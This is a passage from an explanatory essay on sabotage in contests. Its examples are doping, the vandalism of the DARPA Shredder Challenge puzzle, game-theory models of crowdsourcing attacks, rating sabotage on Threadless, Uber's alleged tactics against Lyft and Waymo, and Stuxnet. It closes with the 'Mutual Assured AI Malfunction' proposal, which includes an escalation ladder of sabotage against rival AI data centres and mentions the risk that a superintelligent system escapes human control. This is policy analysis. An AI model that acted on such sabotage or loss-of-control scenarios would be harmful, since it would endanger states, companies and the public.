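There is little direct evidence that larger rewards increase doping. The 2011 surveys cannot settle the question because the result depends on the estimation method. A world title is presumably worth more than a Pan-Arab one, but the birthday method found more doping at the Pan-Arab Games, while the counting method found more at the World Championships.

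Recreational athletes have little or no prize money to win, but Sagoe and colleagues found no significant difference between their doping rates and those of competitive athletes. This suggests that prizes are not the only motive, which fits the laboratory finding that students paid to inflate their scores even when the only reward was a higher rank. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of prizes, however, because the estimates are imprecise and some recreational samples consisted of bodybuilders, who may take drugs to improve their appearance.

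*Cheating in Contests*, a study in the *Journal of Sports Economics*, models closer monitoring and a smaller prize as ways to discourage doping. These measures can backfire if drugs are a substitute for training, because athletes may then train less and dope more.

### Offenders' blood and victims' complaints

A blood or urine sample can expose an athlete whom nobody suspected, because the evidence is in the offender's body. Any physical evidence of sabotage is more likely to be in the victim's work, so officials cannot test random contestants for it and usually need an incident to investigate. But the victim of sabotage has a strong reason to complain and often has the damaged work to show.

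Like sabotage, doping harms clean rivals, but they rarely see it happen, so the authorities depend on tips from people close to the offender as well as tests. UK Anti-Doping's whistleblowing scheme received 185 reports in a year, and information from the scheme led to charges against two people, according to BusinessGhana's *Whistleblowers made 185 reports to doping body*. A victim of sabotage can offer better evidence than most informants, but only after realising the damage was deliberate, and a team whose prototype fails may blame its own engineers instead.

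Recorded cases of sabotage, like positive doping tests, therefore probably understate the true total, but nobody has a comparable estimate of that total. Researchers could put the birthday question to employees of rival firms and ask about sabotage instead of doping, but the method works poorly for rare acts. With 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 1 per cent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish that rate from zero.

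## The DARPA Shredder Challenge: a technology prize and an attack on one team

In 2011, a team from the University of California San Diego entered the Shredder Challenge, a contest organised by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. DARPA had shredded five documents into roughly 10,000 pieces and put pictures of the pieces online. The first team to reassemble the documents and answer questions about their contents would win $50,000. According to Federal News Network, DARPA wanted to know whether soldiers could get intelligence from papers that an enemy had shredded, and whether an enemy could do the same with American papers. Victims of sabotage often cannot tell it from bad luck, but the San Diego team had a record of every move on its project.

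### Three nights of attacks

About 9,000 teams signed up. The winner, a small San Francisco team called All Your Shreds Are Belong to U.S., wrote software that suggested matches for people to check. The journalist Mark Harris writes in *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing* that the San Diego team, led by the computer scientist Manuel Cebrian, relied on volunteers, who would have shared the prize. Each correct match would have earned a volunteer one dollar and that volunteer's recruiter 50 cents. Anyone could join online and move pieces on a shared virtual board. Harris reports that no other team planned to open its platform completely. The San Diego team entered two weeks late, so it had no time to build defences.

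More than 3,600 people joined and solved three puzzles in four days. On 20 November the team was among the top three on DARPA's public leaderboard. According to UC San Diego, someone who had signed up as a volunteer began undoing the crowd's work that night and did so again on the next two nights.

Over 38 hours, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle. One attacker wiped out this progress in about an hour with 416 moves, according to Cebrian's collaborator Iyad Rahwan in *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (Nautilus, 2014). Volunteers noticed the damage and tried to repair it while the team searched its records for patterns of destruction. After each of the two largest attacks, the team took the site offline for several hours and restored a saved version.

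Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist who later analysed the records, could measure only one recovery that volunteers made without the team's help, after a small attack the team had missed. The attacker used 190 moves to break 88 correct matches in just over two minutes. Sixteen volunteers restored 86 of them in a little over three minutes, but they needed 628 moves.

The team could restore the puzzle from backups, but volunteers lost confidence. Hundreds left, and no new productive volunteer joined after the attacks. Harris reports that those who stayed were about two thirds as efficient as before and took nearly ten times as long to recover from setbacks. The team's defences also hindered volunteers by limiting how often they could move a piece and restricting the last puzzle to a group of the best performers. As in the laboratory contests, most of the loss came from people doing less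 work.

The San Diego team finished sixth. The winner completed the last puzzle on 1 December, 11 days after the attacks began. Cebrian said he was "fully confident" that his team could have solved the challenge within a week without the sabotage, which would have been fast enough to win. Nobody can check this claim, because the final puzzle had about 6,000 pieces and the crowd had not yet attempted one that large.

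### The wrong suspect

On 24 November the attacker sent Cebrian an anonymous e-mail that described the attacks accurately. The writer claimed to be a competitor and called crowdsourcing, or using a large open group to do a job, "basically cheating" in a contest about computer vision. The message ended with a play on the name of the leading team. That team's leader, Otavio Good, denied involvement, but the San Diego researchers looked into its members anyway.

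Finding the attacker took about three years. Stefanovitch spent six months on the records and found that most of the people who looked like attackers were honest volunteers, some of whom were moving pieces quickly to repair the damage. Two people had done almost all of the destruction. The sender of the e-mail had boasted of recruiting a crowd of attackers from the message board 4chan, but Stefanovitch found only a tiny attack around the time this supposedly happened. During the first attack, one of the two attackers had used an e-mail address that led back to him.

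Harris interviewed this man, a software engineer whom he calls Adam. Adam had entered the contest with a friend and reached the top 50, but had not expected to win. He said he decided to attack on the spur of the moment and admitted that he did it "for the lulz", internet slang for amusement at somebody else's expense. He had also read the rules and found nothing against it. UC San Diego reported that Cebrian acknowledged the rules did not mention interference with other teams. Adam therefore faced no penalty from the organiser, and the attack took him only a few hours.

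The prize does not explain Adam's attack. Knocking out one of the leaders could move a team in the top 50 up by one place at most, and the teams above it benefited most. If Adam's account is accurate, he did not expect to gain from the damage, so his attack was closer to vandalism than to sabotage in the economists' sense. He gave a more principled motive in the e-mail, but he was still competing and trying to justify himself when he wrote it.

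The leading team had the most obvious motive but apparently had nothing to do with the attack. If DARPA had punished whoever stood to gain most, it would have taken the prize from an innocent winner. The San Diego team recognised the sabotage within hours and had far more complete records than most victims, but no one identified the culprit from them until long after DARPA had awarded the prize.

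### False balloon sightings

Cebrian had already seen a milder form of interference in 2009, when DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 for finding them all. He belonged to the winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which recruited thousands of people and found the balloons in nine hours. According to Harris, only 30 to 40 of the more than 200 sightings reported to the team were accurate.

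At least four in five reports were therefore wrong. Some were elaborate fakes, with doctored photographs or people posing as DARPA officials. Others may have been honest mistakes, and the published accounts do not include the number that came from rival teams, so the figure does not measure sabotage. False sightings also did less harm than the attack on the puzzle. Checking them took the team time, but a false report about one balloon did not affect the true reports about the others.

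### When a higher cost does not deter attacks

After these contests, Cebrian helped develop a model of whether such attacks should be expected. In the model, published in *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014), two teams compete for one prize. Each team first decides whether to work in-house or open its project to a crowd. An in-house project has a productivity of zero, while an open project's productivity is drawn at random between zero and one, and both teams can see it. Each team then decides whether to attack. An attack lowers an open rival's productivity by a fixed amount, called the damage. The team with the higher productivity wins.

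Suppose both teams are open and the leader's advantage is smaller than the damage from an attack. The trailing team could then take the lead by attacking, but the leader could cancel the effect by attacking too. If the prize is 100 and each attack costs 20, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Trailing team attacks | Trailing team does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks | Leader 80, trailing team −20 | Leader 80, trailing team 0 |
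| Leader does not attack | Leader 0, trailing team 80 | Leader 100, trailing team 0 |

In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own behaviour, both teams attack some of the time. If the leader always attacked, the trailing team would give up, and the leader would be wasting money on its attacks. But if the leader then stopped, the trailing team would attack again.

Attacking guarantees the leader victory but takes 20 off its payoff, so it is worthwhile only if the trailing team attacks at least 20 per cent of the time. The trailing team gains 80 if it alone attacks and loses 20 if both teams attack, so attacking is worthwhile for it only if the leader attacks no more than 80 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the trailing team attacks with 20 per cent probability and the leader with 80 per cent probability.

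If the cost of an attack rises to 80, the leader will attack as insurance only if the risk is at least 80 per cent. Because the leader attacks less often, the trailing team's attacks are more likely to go unanswered, which makes them worthwhile despite their cost.

| Cost of an attack | Leader attacks | Trailing team attacks | Trailing team wins | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 4% | 80 |
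| 50 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50 |
| 80 | 20% | 80% | 64% | 20 |

The expected number of attacks is one in every row, and the trailing team's average payoff is always zero. A higher attack cost therefore wastes more money and makes the worse project more likely to win. Naroditskiy and colleagues conclude that free attacks would be best for the players and society.

This conclusion depends on the leader having no defence except attack. If it could instead protect its work completely for 5, it would do so whenever the risk of attack was above 5 per cent, and by the same reasoning the trailing team would attack only 5 per cent of the time. Making protection cheap would therefore deter attacks, even though making attacks expensive does not. The San Diego team's backups did not protect it completely, because they could not bring the volunteers back.

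### Opening up to a crowd

The first decision depends mostly on how much damage an attack does. The table gives each team's average payoff when the prize is 100 and an attack costs 50.

| Teams' choices | Damage of 0.3 | Damage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 37 each | 26 each |
| One open, one in-house | Open team 70, in-house team 15 | Open team 20, in-house team 40 |
| Both in-house | 50 each | 50 each |

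Whatever its rival does, a team does better to open up when the damage is 0.3 and to stay in-house when it is 0.8. In general, both teams open up if the damage is below 0.5. Above that level, both can still open up if attacks are expensive enough, but at a damage of 0.8 an attack would have to cost about 94 per cent of the prize. Naroditskiy and colleagues therefore recommend crowdsourcing for contests in which an attacker can do only limited harm. Two in-house teams do best in the table partly because the model covers only who wins and leaves out the quality of the solution, which matters to an agency that wants its documents reassembled.

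The Shredder Challenge most resembled the case with one open team and one in-house team, since the San Diego team could not strike back at a rival working in private. In that case, the in-house team attacks whenever an attack would turn a certain loss into a certain win and would cost less than the prize, so the random choices play no part.

### Cheaper sabotage in practice

These results seem to conflict with the evidence from judo and with the worked example, where a lower cost of sabotage led to more of it. In the worked example, each rival can do a little more or a little less damage, and one rival's sabotage does not change what the other gains from sabotaging a little more. In the crowdsourcing model, an attack is all or nothing, and the leader's attack makes the trailing team's useless. A higher cost therefore reduces the trailing team's motive to attack, but it also reduces the leader's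 motive to defend itself by attacking.

The conflict shrinks when attacks can fail, a case Naroditskiy and colleagues also analyse. If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, their formulas give the following results.

| Cost as a share of the prize | Who attacks | Expected number of attacks | Chance that the trailing team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 24% | Both teams | 2 | 24% |
| 24–36% | Each team some of the time | 1.7 | 16–36% |
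| 36–60% | Only the trailing team | 1 | 60% |
| Above 60% | Neither team | 0 | 0% |

Here the number of attacks falls as they become more expensive, which fits the judo result. But a moderate increase in cost may deter only the leader, which gives the trailing team its best chance of winning. An organiser who raises the cost has to raise it enough to deter the trailing team too. Even when attacks always succeed, nobody attacks if the cost exceeds the prize.

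*Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* does not test these predictions experimentally, and Naroditskiy and colleagues say their conclusions need checking case by case. The judo fighters' behaviour is better evidence that people respond to the cost of sabotage. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) attributes the attacks in the model to a lack of punishment and proposes a rating system that rewards contestants who comply and punishes those who attack. Such a system has to identify the attacker, which took three years in the Shredder Challenge.

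### Competitors who rate one another's designs

The T-shirt website Threadless holds weekly design contests that average about 400 entries. Designers rate the entries anonymously from zero to five stars, and the company picks several winners from the entries with high average ratings. A designer can therefore hurt a rival by giving the rival's good entry zero stars. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings from nearly 75,000 designers over ten years.

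A rater may give a design zero simply because they dislike it. To account for harsh critics, Riedl and colleagues compared the ratings each designer gave in weeks when they had entered the contest with those they gave in weeks when they had not. They also compared competitors' ratings of each design with ratings from designers who had not entered that week, to account for bad designs. They counted any increase in the chance of a zero rating when the rater was competing as sabotage. They then used a change in the rating rules and a change in incentives to check that the behaviour was strategic.

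On average, competing designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a zero. But about 75 per cent of them rated their own entries, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars.

Competition affected strong and weak designers differently. Riedl and colleagues measured skill by the average score of a designer's earlier entries, which was about 2.3 stars on average. Their estimates imply that competition made a zero about 2.2 percentage points more likely when both the rater and the rated designer averaged three stars, and about 2.5 points less likely when both averaged 1.5. Strong designers thus sabotaged their closest rivals and were lenient towards those who posed no threat, much as the theory of sabotage against the favourite predicts.

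The extra zeros from competitors had little effect on any one result. A typical design received nearly 250 ratings, about a fifth of them from competitors. Even if all those competitors had been three-star designers, the extra zeros would have lowered a three-star design's average by little more than a hundredth of a star, which could matter only in a very close contest. This estimate leaves out milder down-rating, such as giving two stars to a design worth four, so the true effect may be larger.

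The bias was much larger in the laboratory contest with envelopes, where each rival's count noticeably affected the result. A Threadless designer has hundreds of rivals and casts one vote among many. Threadless also encourages designers to help one another, which may make them reluctant to give a colleague a low score.

Weaker designers were less likely to enter future contests after rivals sabotaged them, while stronger ones were more likely to return. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers find fierce competition engaging. The San Diego volunteers reacted more like the weaker designers, perhaps because they had joined to solve a puzzle and had only a few dollars to gain by staying.

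## Uber, Lyft and Waymo: interference in the race for ride-hailing and driverless cars

Ride-hailing companies depend on drivers who can leave whenever they like, much as the San Diego team depended on its volunteers. Uber, founded in 2009, and its smaller American rival Lyft, founded in 2012, run smartphone apps that match passengers with drivers, many of whom use their own cars. Rivals, contractors and journalists have accused Uber of wasting the time of other companies' drivers, recruiting them by deception and secretly tracking them. In 2017 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, accused Uber of using stolen designs.

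### Why investors expected one winner

Passengers want a short wait, so they prefer the app with the most drivers nearby, and drivers prefer the app with the most passengers. If this network effect is strong enough, a small lead can grow until one company has nearly the whole market.

Uber raised money on the belief that ride-hailing was a "winner-takes-most, if not all, market", which the Financial Times called its founding mantra in a passage quoted in SC Innovations' *Second Amended Complaint* (2020). SC Innovations had taken over the legal claims of Sidecar, a ride-hailing company that closed in December 2015. In mid-2014 investors valued Uber at $17 billion and Lyft at about $700 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Investigation details Uber's coordinated plan for undermining the competition*. San Francisco's oldest taxi company later accused Uber of using a $25 billion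 "venture capital war chest" to cover its losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Resolves San Francisco Cab Company’s Predatory Pricing Suit* (2021).

Ride-hailing is less likely to have a single winner because a driver can run two apps at once. A driver who does so shortens riders' waits on both, which gives neither company an advantage. About 60 per cent of Lyft's drivers also drove for Uber, according to a report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Uber Used Software Program Dubbed “Hell” To Spy On Lyft’s Drivers* (2017). Uber stood to gain a great deal if those drivers worked only for it, and most of the alleged interference concerned drivers.

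### Cancelled rides

In January 2014 the car service Gett said that Uber employees in New York had ordered and cancelled more than 100 of its cars in three days. Gett gave CNNMoney (2014) order forms that named more than a dozen Uber employees, including the general manager. Each order revealed a driver's phone number, and an Uber employee then texted the drivers and offered them money to switch. Because every false booking occupied a car that a customer could have had, Gett's chief executive compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which fake requests flood a computer system and keep real users out.

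Uber admitted that its New York team had been "a bit too ambitious" and promised to tone down its tactics. Its manager there told Skift (2014) that the aim was to recruit drivers, who received $10 for each cancelled ride. At that rate, tying up 100 of a rival's cars cost about $1,000. A San Francisco lawyer told CNNMoney that such false bookings would be illegal under California law, but these were made in New York. Gett would not say whether it planned to sue.

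That August, Lyft made a much larger claim, reported in CNNMoney's *Uber's dirty tricks quantified* (2014), that 177 Uber employees had ordered and cancelled 5,560 Lyft rides since 3 October 2013. Lyft said all but 68 of the cancellations came after Uber had promised to tone down its tactics. It got the figure by matching the phone numbers of known Uber recruiters with those of accounts that had cancelled rides. CNNMoney found nothing to suggest that Uber's head office had ordered the cancellations or knew of them.

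Uber called the claim "patently false" in a reply printed in The Next Web's *Uber denies Lyft accusation that its employees canceled thousands of rides* (2014). It argued that a recruiter has to take the ride to meet the driver, so cancelling would defeat the purpose. Uber also alleged, with less evidence, that Lyft's drivers had cancelled 12,900 Uber trips.

Two recruiters, using 36 accounts between them, made 2,204 of the cancellations, or about 40 per cent. The others averaged 19 each in ten months. Some of those could have been ordinary changes of plan, and the published figures don't include a normal passenger's cancellation rate for comparison. One passenger's 300 cancellations in 16 days are harder to explain innocently, and seven drivers identified that passenger as an Uber recruiter.

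### Recruiters with spare phones

Two weeks later the technology site The Verge published internal Uber documents about a program called SLOG. The program gave contractors temporary phones and credit cards so that they could order rides from Lyft and other rivals and try to recruit the drivers on the way. A contractor could earn up to $750 for each new driver. According to The Verge's report, which Gruber (2014) quotes, recruiters cancelled rides partly to avoid detection by Lyft, since the app might send a driver they had already approached.

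On this account, the delays to Lyft's drivers and passengers were a by-product of recruitment, though the recruiters knew they would occur. Uber replied that its marketing never included "intentionally canceling rides", but one contractor told The Verge that Uber was encouraging the practice every day. PYMNTS's *Uber’s Dirty-Trick Tactics Revealed* reports that SLOG had begun with Lyft's launch in New York in mid-July and that Uber was repeating it in other cities.

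Recruiting a rival's drivers is normal competition, and Lyft did it too, offering Uber's drivers cash bonuses and free taco lunches, according to Longreads (2014). But Uber also texted its New York drivers that city rules barred them from working for both companies, which the city's taxi regulator said was untrue.

Ryan Smythe, who drove for both Uber and Lyft, sued Uber over the fake Lyft requests. In *Smythe v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal ruled only that his agreement with Uber did not require him to take this dispute to private arbitration. It did not decide whether Uber had broken the law.

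### The program called "Hell"

In April 2017 the news site The Information reported that Uber had tracked Lyft's drivers from 2014 to early 2016 with a secret program called "Hell". Engadget (2017) explains that Uber created fake Lyft passenger accounts and tricked Lyft's system into thinking they were at locations around a city. Because a ride-hailing app shows passengers the cars near them, a company with enough fake accounts could track much of a rival's fleet.

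Uber could tell from the data which of its drivers also worked for Lyft. It reportedly sent those drivers more passengers than it sent Uber-only drivers, and offered them bonuses for completing a set number of rides a week. The bonuses cost tens of millions of dollars a week.

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber used secret program to track Lyft drivers*, The Information relied on one anonymous source for its report on the program, and Uber did not respond to requests for comment. In September 2017, Fortune's *Uber Is Facing an FBI Investigation Over Software Tracking Lyft Drivers* reported that the FBI was investigating whether the program had illegally interfered with competitors.

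A former Lyft driver also sued, and a federal judge dismissed his case for the third and final time in September 2018 (Courthouse News, *Uber 'Hell'*, 2018). The judge had rejected his wiretapping claim that April because he found that Uber had not "intercepted" the "contents" of any communication, Courthouse News reported. The rulings addressed whether the alleged conduct fit the wording of particular statutes, so they do not establish whether the tracking took place.

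### The files in Waymo v. Uber

Driverless cars could make drivers much less important to ride-hailing companies, and with them the advantage of having the most drivers. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a company developing self-driving trucks. Uber bought Otto that August for $680 million. Waymo later accused Levandowski of downloading more than 14,000 confidential files before he left, including circuit-board designs for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light.

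Sudden resignations and Otto's quick launch had made Waymo suspicious by the summer of 2016, according to Business Insider's *An email fail made Google suspect Uber was copying its self-driving car*. That December, a supplier accidentally copied Waymo on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board. In its *Complaint* (2017), filed on 23 February, Waymo said the board bore "a striking resemblance" to its own secret design.

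Uber denied using Waymo's secrets, and Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself. The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial in February 2018, so the jury never reached a verdict. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Uber's new chief executive, Khosrowshahi (2018), expressed regret and accepted that Waymo employees might have left with files, but maintained that no trade secrets had reached Uber.

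William Alsup, the judge in the civil case, recommended a criminal investigation, and prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one and admitted taking an internal progress report to benefit himself and Uber, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Levandowski received 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and an order to pay Waymo about $756,000. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence, NDTV reported.

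The plea established that Levandowski took a trade secret, but neither case decided whether Uber's engineers had used one. In trade-secret suits between AI developers, it is also difficult to establish whether the defendant used a secret.

### Raising rivals' costs

Some of these acts slowed a rival down and others took something from it.

| Alleged act | Effect on the rival | Type of act |
|---|---|---|
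| Ordering and cancelling rides | Occupies its drivers | Sabotage |
| Telling drivers they may not work for both companies | Leaves it fewer drivers | Sabotage |
| Recruiting drivers during a ride | Moves drivers to Uber | Ordinary recruitment by deceptive means |
| Tracking drivers through fake accounts | Reveals who they are and where they work | Espionage |
| Taking Waymo's files | Reveals designs but leaves the originals intact | Espionage |
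| Driver bonuses and low fares | Makes drivers and passengers more expensive to attract | Ordinary competition, unless predatory |

The last row is the hardest to classify. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can profit by making a competitor's business more expensive to run, even if its own costs also rise. In a hypothetical example, a bonus for exclusive drivers costs a large company 20 cents per ride. Its smaller rival then has to pay a dollar more per ride to attract the remaining drivers, and fares rise by 50 cents. If the number of rides stays the same, the large company earns 30 cents more per ride and the rival earns 50 cents less.

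Predatory pricing means selling below cost until a rival leaves the market, then charging more. The predator loses money at first and may never recover it. Raising a rival's costs, by contrast, can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays.

Much of this conduct is lawful because it looks the same as normal business. A bonus that makes drivers scarce for Lyft also raises drivers' pay. Exclusive contracts, lawsuits and demands for stricter regulation can also raise a rival's costs, and each can have a legitimate purpose. Economists define sabotage by intention, which a court often has to infer from internal documents.

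In the late 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned for legal limits on voltage that would have removed a competitor's advantage. His company sold direct current, while George Westinghouse's sold alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances because it could travel at high voltage. Harold Brown, an engineer who killed animals with alternating current in public demonstrations, helped get Westinghouse generators chosen for New York's first electric chair. In 1889 a newspaper printed letters taken from Brown's office showing that he had worked with Edison's company. The campaign failed, and alternating current became the standard. But high-voltage wires did kill people, so a legislator could have had good reasons to support a limit.

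### Whether interference decided the winner

Interference probably had little to do with Uber's lead over Lyft. Investors already valued Uber at about 24 times as much as Lyft in mid-2014, before SLOG began. Lyft counted 5,560 cancellations, or about 18 a day across the United States. If each one wasted 15 minutes, the total was about 1,400 hours, or eight months' work for one full-time driver. The value of that time was tiny compared with bonuses of tens of millions of dollars a week.

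The damage may have been greater in particular places. A hundred cancellations in three days could hurt a small company in one city, and longer waits could drive away passengers and then drivers. The network effect would magnify an early setback, but none of the published figures measure this effect.

"Hell" could have done more harm than the cancellations because Uber could use it to decide where to direct its bonuses. Lyft still kept growing and raised a lot of money in 2016, which seems to have helped end the program. Lyft survived as a smaller rival, so any effect would have been on its market share and costs, which the subsidies also affected.

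Sidecar is the company most likely to have lost because of interference. In its complaint, it blamed both fake ride requests and fares below cost, but it also said Uber had enough money to outlast its competitors in a price war. If so, Sidecar might have failed even without the fake requests. A judge let the antitrust claims proceed in May 2020 because Sidecar had plausibly alleged that Uber could recoup its losses later (Law Street Media, *Court Rules that Uber Must Face Antitrust Suit*). Sidecar permanently withdrew the case in August 2021, apparently after a settlement (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival*, 2021), so no court ruled on why it went out of business.

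Uber did not win the driverless race, even if any secrets reached it. It sold its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora in 2020 and later began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its own app.

### From the act to public knowledge

| Alleged act | Began | Became public | Delay | Main source of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Gett rides | Mostly mid-January 2014 | 24 January 2014 | About a week | Gett's order records |
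| Cancelled Lyft rides | October 2013 | August 2014 | 10 months | Lyft's account data |
| SLOG | July 2014 | August 2014 | 6 weeks | Contractors and leaked documents |
| "Hell" | 2014 | April 2017 | 2 to 3 years | One anonymous source |
| Download of Waymo's files | Around the end of 2015 | February 2017 | About 14 months | A misdirected e-mail and Waymo's own inquiry |

The two cases of espionage took longest to come out. A cancelled booking leaves the victim with a record and an annoyed driver, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Insiders exposed SLOG and "Hell", as they had exposed the cheating in Formula One. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only acts that somebody eventually discovered. Lyft could also have gone public sooner, since it released its figures only when CNNMoney asked for them.

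### The settlement and the prize

Waymo had earlier sought at least $1 billion, an apology and an independent monitor, according to Carrier Management (2018). It settled for 0.34 per cent of Uber's shares and a promise that Uber would not use Waymo's confidential information. The shares were worth about $245 million if Uber was worth $72 billion, but Axios' *Stunner* (2018) notes that the investment firm SoftBank had recently bought Uber stock at a much lower price. Axios suggests that the sum was small partly because Waymo had not shown economic harm. In the criminal case, Levandowski accepted an estimate that the loss from the document he admitted stealing was no more than $1.5 million.

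The expected prize was far larger, although nobody could value it precisely. Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion in August 2018 and cut their estimate to $105 billion a year later. Even on the lower estimate, the settlement was less than a quarter of one per cent of Waymo's value.

If stolen designs had raised Uber's chance of winning a $105 billion prize by one percentage point, they would have been worth $1.05 billion, more than four times the settlement. If Uber had expected a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty it anticipated would have had to be $2.1 billion to cancel out that gain.

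## Stuxnet and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

No court or governing body can fine a government as the FIA fined McLaren, so a state that wants to keep a rival from winning a technological race has to stop the rival itself, often without knowing how far along the rival is. The best-known modern attempt is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2025 three American authors proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep states from racing to build the most powerful AI.

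### Stuxnet at Natanz

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at much higher enrichment, a bomb. Natanz produced it in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from UN inspectors' reports that in late 2009 or early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges it had installed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, puts the damage at a similar share, about 11 per cent of the centrifuges that Stuxnet could have affected.

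Centrifuges of that model broke often, and the plant reportedly replaced up to a tenth of them in an ordinary year. The inspectors could see machines leaving but did not know why. In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus found the software on an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. By then Stuxnet had been spreading for about a year, and researchers at the security company Symantec later traced an earlier version to November 2007. Outside analysts needed several more months to work out what the software was for.

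The case against a particular state rested at first on inference. Stuxnet had a very narrow target, most of the infected computers were in Iran, and the work had clearly taken a lot of money and expertise. The United States and Israel had the motive. But the San Diego puzzle team had inferred the wrong suspect from motive, and a programmer can plant misleading clues. The most persuasive evidence came from insiders, as it had in Formula One. In June 2012 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the two countries had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has formally acknowledged it.

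Nobody has settled how much time Iran lost. American officials told the newspaper that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period. Both could be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded faster. That is hard to check because there was no comparable plant that escaped sabotage, whereas the studies of Spanish football could use a second competition as a comparison.

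Iran did not give up enrichment, however long Stuxnet delayed it. The sabotage could not have deterred anyone while it was secret, because a government that blames its own engineers for a breakdown has no reason to expect a rival to cause another.

At Natanz, the attackers could roughly follow Iran's progress through published inspections, and Iran apparently failed to recognise the attack. The Norwegian heavy-water raid of February 1943 differed on both counts. Commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water, a material useful in some nuclear reactors. The Allies feared that Germany would use it to develop an atomic bomb. The Germans knew at once that saboteurs had struck, and they had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, and in February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying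 heavy water towards Germany, which killed civilians. Germany was not close to building a bomb, though this was not obvious to the Allies. It had decided against an all-out effort in 1942, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to strike first because the other could still strike back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale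 AI at the time.

The proposal starts with what a state would lose by coming second. A country with the only superintelligence might develop new weapons quickly enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even by making their nuclear missiles useless. If it lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and would not trust a promise of peaceful use. In the worked example's terms, the prize gap is enormous, and much of it is the harm that losing would do.

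The rival can also act against the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. It adds that most AI laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

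Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder for a state worried about a rival's AI project. The state would start with covert sabotage and could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

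The threat of sabotage is supposed to produce restraint because both sides can make it. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before completion has little reason to bid for dominance, and may prefer to negotiate limits and inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They think states will threaten sabotage anyway, and they propose ways to make this less dangerous, such as discussing which projects would provoke an attack and building data centres far from towns.

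*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND paper whose basic game ends in mutual sabotage, gives less reason to expect restraint. Its author, Philip Root, adds repeated encounters, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on the same dangers, so the two accounts are more similar than their starting points suggest.

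### How certain the sabotage has to be

Deterrence can work by punishment, which makes a state worse off even if its project succeeds, or by denial, which makes success unlikely. Most steps on the MAIM ladder work by denial, but the wider hostilities at the top are punishment, which MIRI considers much more likely to get out of control.

Denial becomes less reliable as the prize grows. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10, to use invented figures. The state does better to race unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of defeating the project. If the prize is worth 1,000, that chance has to exceed 99 per cent. A government that dislikes risk might be deterred by a lower chance of sabotage succeeding, while one that fears a rival's victory might race whatever the odds.

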